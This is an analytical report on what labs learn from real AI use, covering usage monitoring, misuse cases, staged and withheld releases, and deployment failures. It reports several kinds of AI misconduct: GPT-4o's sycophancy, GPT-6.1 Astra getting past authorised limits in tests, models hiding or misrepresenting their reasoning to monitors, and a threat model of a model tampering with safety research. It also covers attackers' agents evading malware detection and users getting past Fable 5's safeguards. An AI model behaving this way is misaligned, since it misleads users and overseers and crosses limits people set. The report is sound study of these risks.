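
To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio identified the right category for 94% of them, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy may be lower on real conversations, which shift between topics more. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

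When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it switches off some of the privacy protections. It keeps small clusters, skips the final audit and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. In one case, Clio grouped many accounts that were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them.

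Clio can also show where the classifiers go wrong. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, and compared its ratings with the classifiers' flags. Across clusters, the two agreed fairly well (correlation 0.71). But the classifiers often flagged people asking for help with a CV and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing a monster's combat statistics. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestrained role play on sensitive themes. Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's ratings as correct, so this comparison can't reveal abuse that both the model and the classifiers miss.

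Clio is least useful for the cases that worry labs most. It finds patterns shared by many conversations, so it would probably miss one person planning serious harm. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that it can't prove that a particular kind of misuse is absent.

### What people use chatbots for

Labs can study ordinary use with similar methods. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. They used an automated system to classify the messages and, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. The study covered only consumer plans, so it left out companies using the models through business accounts or the API.

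Only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, according to figures quoted by National Review, while about 10% asked for tutoring or teaching. Writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. In about two-thirds of all writing messages, users wanted ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text they already had, rather than produce new text.

Claude's users are different, with web and mobile app development alone accounting for more than 10% of the million conversations that Tamkin and colleagues analysed. Because a lab's logs cover only its own customers, they can't establish what people in general do with AI.

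Anthropic (2026) replaced week-long samples with a continuous one in the latest edition of its Economic Index, from June. Personal uses made up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. These patterns are what one would expect, which gives some reassurance that the automated labels reflect actual use.

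The index also reports that a typical conversation to write a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the ordinary chat product or Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks. In Claude Code, which works more independently, a typical session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt. This difference matters for safety because, as use shifts towards agents, a monitor has fewer human messages to show what a person wants and has to judge more from what the model does.

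Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users and linked their answers to their usage. 86% said AI had made them faster, and 68% said they were learning more. People who handed whole tasks to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and job prospects. This may be because delegating work helps, or because enthusiasts delegate more. Anthropic acknowledges that the survey doesn't represent the general population. About 30% of the respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. The programmers in METR's study thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, so the 86% is weak evidence of real gains.

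The most common use of a system also isn't always the most valuable one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports on 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. Data analysis was the main use, but the scientists Anthropic surveyed thought developing ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results.

### 1.2 million people a week

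In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how many users show signs of crisis in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied the percentages to ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
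| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows don't add up to a total.

Rare conditions are hard to count, even with a good detector. Suppose 0.15% of 800 million users are in suicidal crisis, and a detector finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It would correctly flag 960,000 people and wrongly flag about 800,000. These false positives can inflate an estimate. If the detector instead flagged 0.15% of users in total, about 500,000 people would actually be in crisis. OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty and says its estimates may change materially, but it didn't publish its detector's error rates with them.

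The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's distress worse. People in distress may turn to a chatbot because it is available in the middle of the night, and OpenAI has no comparable group of people without one. ChatGPT's replies may have helped some of the 1.2 million people and worsened the crisis for others.

OpenAI says an update to GPT-5 cut undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65% in real use. The benefit is hard to judge because OpenAI gave no starting rate. If 10% of replies had been bad before the update, 3.5% would be bad after it, and if each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant reply a week, 42,000 would still get a bad one each week. If the starting rate had been 1%, the number would be 4,200. The definition of a bad reply is also uncertain, since the clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77%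 of the time.

These estimates still reveal problems that a trial with a thousand participants could easily miss. A problem that affects one in 700 ChatGPT users affects more people than live in many large cities. OpenAI responded by adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model.

### Misuse that labs caught

Labs also publish reports on the criminals and spies they find. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024. These totals don't show how common misuse is, or whether it is growing, because a lab that improves its detection will catch more people even if misuse stays the same.

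Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, the group's AI agents rewrote it until it escaped detection. The case shows that a capable attacker has used a model in a way that pre-release tests can only suggest is possible, though it doesn't show how much harm AI added.

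Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical. All but one involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception was a case of illicit distillation, which involved a more capable model. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce the ability of its more capable models to do harmful cyber work. This may be why the other cases didn't involve them, but people skilled enough to get past those safeguards may also have been skilled enough to avoid detection.

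Some misuse may also move to other models. Anthropic says that researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and one from another American lab. A company that looked only at its best-protected model would have counted this as misuse prevented.

### More code, but not much more software

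Outside researchers can study some effects of AI systems without a lab's logs. For example, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics* (2026) points out that coding agents leave visible traces in public software projects.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined such records for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, with data on their use of AI. They used a matched event study, which compares people before and after they adopt a tool with similar people who haven't adopted it. The cumulative increase in commits, which are saved changes to code, was 40% with autocomplete, 140% once interactive agents were added and 180% with autonomous agents. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%.

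Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and take responsibility for releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that neither easily replaces the other.

A calculation shows how strong this limit can be. Suppose output depends equally on coding, A, and human work, H, both of which start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, a standard formula for output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). If coding rises by 180%, to 2.8, and human work stays the same, output rises by about 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, but the result is close to the 30% that Demirer and colleagues observed.

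Anthropic's internal experience supports the same conclusion. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the company's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

The 180% figure is less reliable than a result from a randomised trial, because developers choose when to adopt a tool. A large new project may lead a developer both to adopt an agent and to write more code, and matching developers on their past activity won't fully remove this problem. METR's trial avoided it and found a slowdown. The results don't necessarily conflict, because METR timed individual tasks with older tools, and developers can make more commits without finishing each task faster, by working longer or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

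Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. A lab that measured benefit by the amount of code written would greatly overstate what the public has gained so far.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Researchers disagree more about the effect on jobs. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Lambert and Schindler dispute the argument that AI is to blame.

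Exposed occupations differ from others in more than their exposure to AI. Software companies might hire fewer beginners because they hired too many a few years earlier, or because borrowing has become more expensive. Comparing workers within the same company controls for shocks that affect the whole company, but not for those that mainly affect beginners. The case against AI as the cause would be stronger if young workers had fared just as badly at similar companies that hardly used it.

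Reports from single companies can't establish how AI affects junior jobs in general. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hiring fell from 27% to 9%, according to Business Today, but Anthropic develops AI and uses it more heavily than most employers. In Anthropic's survey, more than a third of respondents gave a junior colleague a greater than 60% chance of losing their job within a year. This measures how worried respondents were, and they were disproportionately programmers and managers.

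Even if AI caused the whole gap, no lab could work out its own share from its logs. An employer that stops hiring graduates may use models from several companies, and the graduates it didn't hire don't appear in any of those companies' data.

### Copies that nobody can watch

All the monitoring described so far requires the lab to run the model, so it can't cover open weights. A lack of reported misuse is therefore very weak evidence about what people do with them.

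Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers, similarly limits what developers of hosted models can monitor. Anthropic says that between May and July 2026 it observed more than 151 million exchanges in which people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba collected Claude's answers, mainly to train Alibaba's own models. Anthropic could ban the accounts once it had found them, but it can't monitor the models trained on the answers. It warns that its safeguards don't carry over to models trained this way, which can gain dangerous capabilities even if the collected exchanges contain little about biology or hacking.

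Anthropic's logs can also include people who don't know they are using Claude. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, while its customers believed they were using its Kimi model. Some of the requests contained passwords and internal company code. Those customers had never agreed to let Anthropic handle their data, and an analysis of Claude's users could easily have counted them as users.

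### Who should see the data

A lab's usage data could help outsiders check its claims, but the lab usually decides what to share. Partnership on AI complains in *Tech Industry Leaders Can Shape Responsible AI Beyond Model Deployment* that public knowledge of AI's effects comes mainly from occasional investigative journalism. It argues that companies should collect and share data on what happens after they deploy their models. This would help people recognise useful applications and reduce harms, give policymakers evidence for their rules, and let companies learn from each other and develop common standards. It praises Anthropic's Economic Index as an example, but says such sharing is not yet normal in the industry.

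Companies have several reasons to resist. Tamkin and colleagues mention that users tell chatbots sensitive things, that reading conversations can distress human reviewers, that there are far too many conversations to read, and that competitors could learn about a company's customers from usage data. Clio largely solves the two problems with reading conversations, at a low price, and it reduces the privacy problem without removing it, but it doesn't resolve the concern about competitors.

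Bad publicity probably also deters companies from publishing such figures. OpenAI's estimate led to reports that more than a million people a week might show suicidal tendencies while using its product. A rival that never counted such users, or never published the number, would have avoided those reports and could have looked safer, even if its chatbot treated people worse.

Partnership on AI thinks companies should act voluntarily because governments have slowed their work on regulation. That may be the quickest way to get some data, and the Economic Index shows that a company can publish a lot without obvious commercial damage. But under a voluntary system each company chooses what to report, and it is much easier to publish how many people use a product to draft reports than how often its safeguards fail. Requiring every large provider to report the same few figures would remove most of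 the disadvantage of publishing before competitors do.

In 2022, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. By late 2026, it was planning regular community safety reports and had published a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour by its models, with six initial reports. Regular figures would be most useful if OpenAI kept its definitions fixed and published its detectors' error rates. It has warned that later estimates of users in crisis may not be comparable with the first ones, in which case outsiders won't be able to tell whether the number has risen or fallen from 1.2 million.

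## Cases in which a lab held back or released in stages

Labs have had to make release decisions before any data from real use existed. The history of a release can show what a lab feared, what it knew at the time and what happened next, but not how the opposite decision would have turned out.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text, from a news story to a product review, for several paragraphs. The company warned that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam and abuse.

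OpenAI had very little evidence about any of these uses. Its staff had read the model's output and found some of it convincing. But the most famous sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns, was the best of ten tries. Nobody had measured whether readers would believe such text, or whether propagandists wanted it. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong.

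It published the smallest of four versions at once and the others over almost nine months:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Its own reading of samples |
| May | 355 million | Use of the small version, and guesses about how soon others would build a copy |
| August | 774 million | A survey of readers, and talks with groups building similar models |
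| November | 1.5 billion | Studies by four universities, and no strong evidence of misuse |

OpenAI gave four universities early access to the larger versions of GPT-2. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) collected the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. In a Cornell study, people rated the credibility of text from the three larger versions at an average of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, in order of model size. The largest version scored only slightly higher than the second largest, which supported publishing it once the second largest was out. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. This showed that extremists could use the model, but it was not evidence that any had done so.

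OpenAI also built a detector that recognised text from the largest version of GPT-2 about 95% of the time, but said it wasn't accurate enough to use alone. If GPT-2 wrote 1% of the posts on a website, and the detector were right 95% of the time about both posts by GPT-2 and posts by people, only about one in six of the posts it flagged would be by GPT-2.

In August, before the last release, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing. They argued that withholding the original protected nobody, because anyone with that much money could do the same. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced his own copy in June but decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI.

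Critics had objected from the start. Anima Anandkumar, who led machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing other scientists, who couldn't check its results without the model. Supporters answered that labs would one day build something truly dangerous and needed practice at holding back. I think both sides were right. GPT-2 itself probably didn't justify a nine-month delay, but the delay did other people fairly little harm.

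The absence of widespread GPT-2 propaganda doesn't settle the dispute. The model may have been too weak to be worth misusing, the delay may have given websites time to prepare, or some misuse may have gone unnoticed. The students' copy offers a partial test, since anyone could download a full-sized model for almost eleven weeks before OpenAI published its own, and no widespread fake news followed. But few people outside the field knew about the copy, and eleven weeks is a short time to organise a campaign.

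### AlphaFold

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The shape largely determines what a protein does, so the predictions help people looking for new drugs. In principle, they could also help someone alter a toxin or a virus. Another worry was that scientists might spend years building on a wrong prediction.

DeepMind had excellent evidence that AlphaFold was accurate, because in 2020 it easily won CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. To judge the risk of misuse, DeepMind relied on expert opinion. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (2022) describes how it consulted more than 30 specialists in fields such as biology, security and ethics. DeepMind decided that the benefits of openness far outweighed the risks.

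A good argument supported that judgement. An attacker who knows a protein's shape still has to make the protein, get it to work and deliver it to a victim, and AlphaFold doesn't help much with those steps. In a later trial by Hong and colleagues, beginners struggled with much more routine laboratory work, even with chatbots to advise them.

In July 2021, DeepMind published AlphaFold's code. A week later, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of about 350,000 predicted protein structures. Until then, laboratories had determined the structures of roughly 100,000 different proteins. The database included nearly all human proteins and gave a confidence score for each part of every prediction. The scores were an important safeguard for honest users, because AlphaFold was confident about only 58% of the amino acids in human proteins.

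A year later, the AlphaFold database held more than 200 million protein structures, and over 500,000 researchers had used it. Nobody has publicly linked an attack to AlphaFold, though misuse of a downloaded copy would be hard to detect.

The effect of withholding AlphaFold is easier to guess than in most cases. On the day DeepMind's paper appeared, a group at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, a somewhat less accurate rival system, along with its code. If DeepMind had kept AlphaFold to itself, both biologists and people with bad intentions would have worked with a slightly worse tool for a while.

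In 2024 DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, which went beyond earlier versions by modeling how proteins bind to DNA and drug molecules. At first, people could use it only through a website with daily limits. Scientists protested that they couldn't check the published results, and six months later DeepMind released the code and gave academics access to the weights. A sister company, Isomorphic Labs, uses the same technology to design drugs, so the limits protected a business as well as the public, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

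### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic feared that attackers would use Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could repair them. In March, Fortune (2026) described a leaked draft of the announcement, in which Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and expected similar models to follow. Anthropic planned to release it first to a small group of users and share what it learned with defenders.

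The draft also noted that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release. A company with too few chips to serve everyone has a reason to limit access apart from safety, so the small launch is weaker evidence of caution than it seems. The danger was still real, as Anthropic's own tests had indicated, and the UK AI Security Institute soon saw the model complete a simulated attack on a company network.

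In April 2026, Anthropic announced the model and gave it only to selected organisations. Its own staff were already using it heavily for coding and other work, according to Anthropic's risk report that month. Mozilla, one of the early partners, repaired 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Those repairs are the best evidence for giving defenders early access, because each one protects everybody who installs the update. Nobody knows how many of those flaws an attacker would have found and used if the model had been public in April.

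On 9 June, Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 with heavy safeguards and Mythos 5 without them. The company described Fable 5 as "a Mythos-class model that we’ve made safe for ...", according to Gizmodo. Mythos 5 went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders. The defenders' head start over the public had lasted about two months, far less than the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues calculated for a simple case. But if Fable 5's safeguards held, attackers still lacked access to the model's dangerous capabilities, and the head start continued.

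#### The hidden downgrades

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Anthropic had been quietly downgrading certain requests to Fable 5 as one of its safeguards, and that it changed course within two days of the release after users and other critics complained.

Anthropic was right to stop hiding a safeguard that quietly weakened the model's answers. Far more honest people than attackers use such a product, and a hidden safeguard can mislead them. A programmer who gets a poor answer may trust it, or waste an afternoon rewording a question that the model was never going to answer as well as it could. Outside researchers may publish test scores that understate what the model can do. Secrecy does have some benefit, because an attacker who meets an open refusal learns exactly which request failed and can reword it until it works, while a quietly weakened answer reveals less. But determined attackers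 would probably notice the difference in quality anyway.

#### The suspension

The US government restricted Fable 5 days after its release, and both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were out of service for about 18 days. The pressure to switch the models off therefore came from the government rather than from Anthropic's safety staff.

The government was apparently concerned that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* explains that Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too great a cyber risk for the public, so if users could easily remove the safeguards that separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, the public had received a model that Anthropic had already ruled out releasing.

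A clash was more likely because President Trump had signed an executive order in the week before the launch, asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. Federal testers can't have had 30 days with Fable 5 unless Anthropic gave it to them before the order was signed.

Fable 5 returned after an 18-day suspension, and Anthropic has since updated it. The suspension shows that a hosted model can be withdrawn within days, but not that the model was dangerous. Nobody has published a count of attacks that the suspension prevented, and defenders also lost access to the model.

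According to the critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June, and by doing so had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is plausible, but he was defending his company's record, and an outsider can't check how large the lead was.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

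OpenAI's worry about GPT-6 Astra was much like Anthropic's about Mythos Preview. In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the top level for cyber capability in its safety framework, and slowed the release. Its experts had seen the model break into a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later.

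OpenAI released the model despite its Critical rating but restricted access to its most dangerous skill. Paying customers got a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, while vetted security teams got more access to the skill, in stages and under monitoring.

Those teams have reported many repaired flaws, and no public evidence shows that ordinary customers have used Astra for a major attack. It is hard to tell how much each measure contributed, because OpenAI introduced the refusals, the vetting and the monitoring together, and nobody has seen what customers would do without one of them.

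With GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor, OpenAI was more concerned about what the model would do without being asked than about what customers would ask it to do. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), reported that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI's own researchers had voiced concerns, and that the company spoke of having to balance capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI cancelled the public release it had planned for October.

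The capability at issue was persistence, which means continuing to work on a task despite obstacles. Customers want an agent to try another server if a download fails, for example. But some obstacles are deliberate. If the agent lacks permission to open a folder, somebody may have decided that it shouldn't see the contents, and finding another way in would then be unauthorized access.

Suppose an agent meets 100 obstacles in a day, of which 90 are accidental faults and 10 are deliberate limits (the numbers are invented). Getting around every obstacle would let it finish its work but cross 10 limits, while stopping at every obstacle would mean abandoning 90 tasks it should have finished. An agent that correctly identifies nine in ten of each kind would still cross one limit a day and needlessly abandon nine tasks.

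Persistence and obedience conflict only to the extent that the model fails to recognise a deliberate limit. Training that rewards a model only for finishing tasks will tend to make this worse, because it rewards getting round deliberate limits as well as accidental obstacles. Clear instructions can help, as they did in AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, but a lab can't count on every customer to write them.

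Customers lost less when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra than they would have with an entirely new model, because they could keep using GPT-6 Astra and missed only the improvement. It is unknown whether the decision also spared them a serious accident, because the failures happened in OpenAI's own tests and the company hasn't given outsiders enough detail to estimate how often they would have happened in ordinary work. OpenAI also paused much of its training around the same time, after an incident with another model.

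### Models that stay inside the company

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes the company as saying that the model was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but that the jump was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff were using it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it.

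Xataka's *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos* reported that Anthropic considered Model 2 too powerful for the public. But Anthropic told Axios, for *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Model 2 is therefore a poor example of a company sacrificing a product for safety, though it illustrates internal deployment very well.

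Keeping a model internal prevents strangers from misusing it through a public service, but the model itself could still do damage without any outside customers. Anthropic's April risk report describes a model that uses its access to tamper with the company's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of this kind of risk from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent security incidents. It found no sign that Model 2 was worse aligned than Mythos 5. But it was less confident than in earlier reports about what its models could do, since they had become too capable for its most concrete tests. Xataka adds that Anthropic didn't run its full set of tests on Model 2 because it didn't plan to release the model.

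That last choice makes sense if testing is meant to protect the public from a product, but much less if the model is helping to write the company's software and prepare the training of its successors. A fault could then reach the public later, through a model that went through every test. Nobody outside the company can say whether a full set of tests would have found anything.

#### The staff debate

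By November, Mills reported, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models to the public. Some wanted to limit all such models to internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training them. They argued that researchers don't yet know how to control the strongest models. Some models seemed to hide their reasoning or write misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Several employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

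In one version of the idea, the companies would sell what their best models produce but keep the models themselves. This is plausible. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. If a proof is correct, mathematicians everywhere can use it without access to the model.

Keeping the most capable models inside the companies that built them would prevent much ordinary misuse, but I doubt it would make the most dangerous ones safe. If a company can't control a model, its own network is one of the worst places for it, because that network also stores the weights of the company's other models. Many faults that millions of users would have reported would also stay hidden. A few companies would have sole use of the most capable systems, which is the concentration of power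 that Solaiman warned about.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has adopted the policy. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said its responsibility begins in training and extends to its own use of its models. It also pointed to a delay, which it explained more fully six days later.

### Anthropic's announcement of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic published Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that proposes laws for frontier AI and lists steps the company has taken by itself. News reports disagreed about what it had delayed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) put the training first, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* began with the release. Both happened. The essay describes three separate delays:

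| What Anthropic delayed | Reason it gave | Length |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models | Until they improve |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | No date given |
| Pretraining of its next model | Security of the weights, and better alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |

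Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on the first two delays but applies the six-week figure to them. That can't be right, because the six weeks concern a model that hasn't been trained yet, so the company can't be withholding it from customers or staff.

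#### What Anthropic feared, and what it knew

The three delays address different concerns. The hold on general release is meant to prevent misuse by customers. Anthropic had some reason to doubt its classifiers, since it had admitted in August that a gap in one of them had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to a security blogger's reading of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The limit on internal use is meant to protect the company from what a model might do to it. The delay to pretraining is mostly meant to guard against theft and to help build a model with better values from the start.

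Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that neither an incident nor any credible concern that one had occurred led Anthropic to delay pretraining. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, writes that the company had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was moving over 100 more employees to safety work. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The number of issues fixed is a poor measure of the danger unless one knows how many of them a thief could have used.

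It makes sense to do this work before training. Once a model exists, somebody can steal it, and a company that has just spent a lot of money training it will feel pressure to use it. Anthropic could also extend the delay in January if it wasn't satisfied with its progress.

#### What the six weeks cost

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months, so six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

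The delay could still protect that lead. If theft of the weights would wipe out the whole lead, and the lead were all that mattered, six weeks of security work would need to lower the chance of theft by about 12 percentage points to justify the delay with a twelve-month lead, or 23 points with a six-month lead. Those are large reductions to expect from six weeks. The case for the delay is stronger if one also counts the harm thieves could do with the model, or the benefit of better alignment.

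*Same Song, New Ticker* is skeptical. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November or will see the training start, so the company is the only source for both. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose by about 7% when the essay came out, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

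The same post contains the best reason to believe the delay was real. Anthropic had already told investors, in a prospectus filed on 26 October, that it was postponing a pretraining run by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus could lead to legal trouble, so the company probably did postpone something. The complaint about products is weaker, because an update to an existing model can be safe enough to sell while a more capable model isn't, and Amodei never claimed to have stopped all releases.

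The new training date hasn't arrived, so it is too early to know the effects of the delay. Amodei hopes that rivals will copy the company's precautions, partly because those precautions attract good staff. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this sometimes works, but argues that a company has to stay near the front to have such influence, which makes its rivals hurry too. If rivals continue at full speed, Anthropic will have lost six weeks relative to them, and nobody will be able to say what an earlier start would have changed.

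#### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Safety and security research can begin as soon as the company approves a model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

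The wait slows capabilities research only slightly, because that research continues with the previous model. If a new model made the research a hypothetical 20% faster, a 14-day wait would lose about three days' work. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, which at the same rate would lose 12 to 18 days. The loss would grow if models came to do most of the research, which is the situation the rule is meant for.

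More immediately, a two-week wait gives Anthropic time to look for faults before a model begins to shape its successor. Some faults will show up in that time, but others won't, particularly if the model recognises when it is being tested. Anthropic hasn't tried longer and shorter waits to see how many faults it would find with each.

The rule also depends on a distinction that is hard to draw, because a method that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research assistant. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic decides for itself how to classify each project.

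## Cases in which something went wrong

Failures are easier to study than decisions to hold a model back, because a lab can rarely show what it prevented. Investigators can date a failure and ask who knew what beforehand. In most of the well-documented failures of 2025 and 2026, someone saw a sign of trouble early, but it either never reached a person who could stop the work or seemed too minor to outweigh good results elsewhere.

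### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

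OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so their ratings probably made the model even more sycophantic.

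Most of the evidence before launch was favourable. OpenAI's automated tests of skill and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who received the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

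OpenAI has expert testers who spend time talking to each new model. Some said that the update felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these vague warnings against good figures. It launched the update because the users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The figures were weaker evidence than they looked, because the update was partly trained on users' approval and then partly judged by it. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial, so the trial can't expose the flattery. The testers judged the model by a different standard, so their unease, though vague, deserved more weight than it seemed to.

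OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI now treats behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it can only measure them roughly and A/B test results are good. It also added tests for sycophancy and promised to announce small updates and their known limitations. The new rule would have allowed testers to stop the April update, but someone still has to judge how much unease justifies blocking a launch.

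### Grok's sexualised images

The misuse of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, followed a public warning. In August 2025, journalists reported that a "spicy" setting in Grok's image and video generator had produced topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift. xAI's usage policy already forbade pornographic depictions of real people and sexualised images of children. In late December, users of the social network X began asking Grok in large numbers to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly.

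X restricted Grok's image feature to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. Fewer people could then use it to put real people into revealing clothing, but subscribers still could. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. X then announced that it would stop all users from making these images with Grok on the network. The European Commission opened its own investigation later that month.

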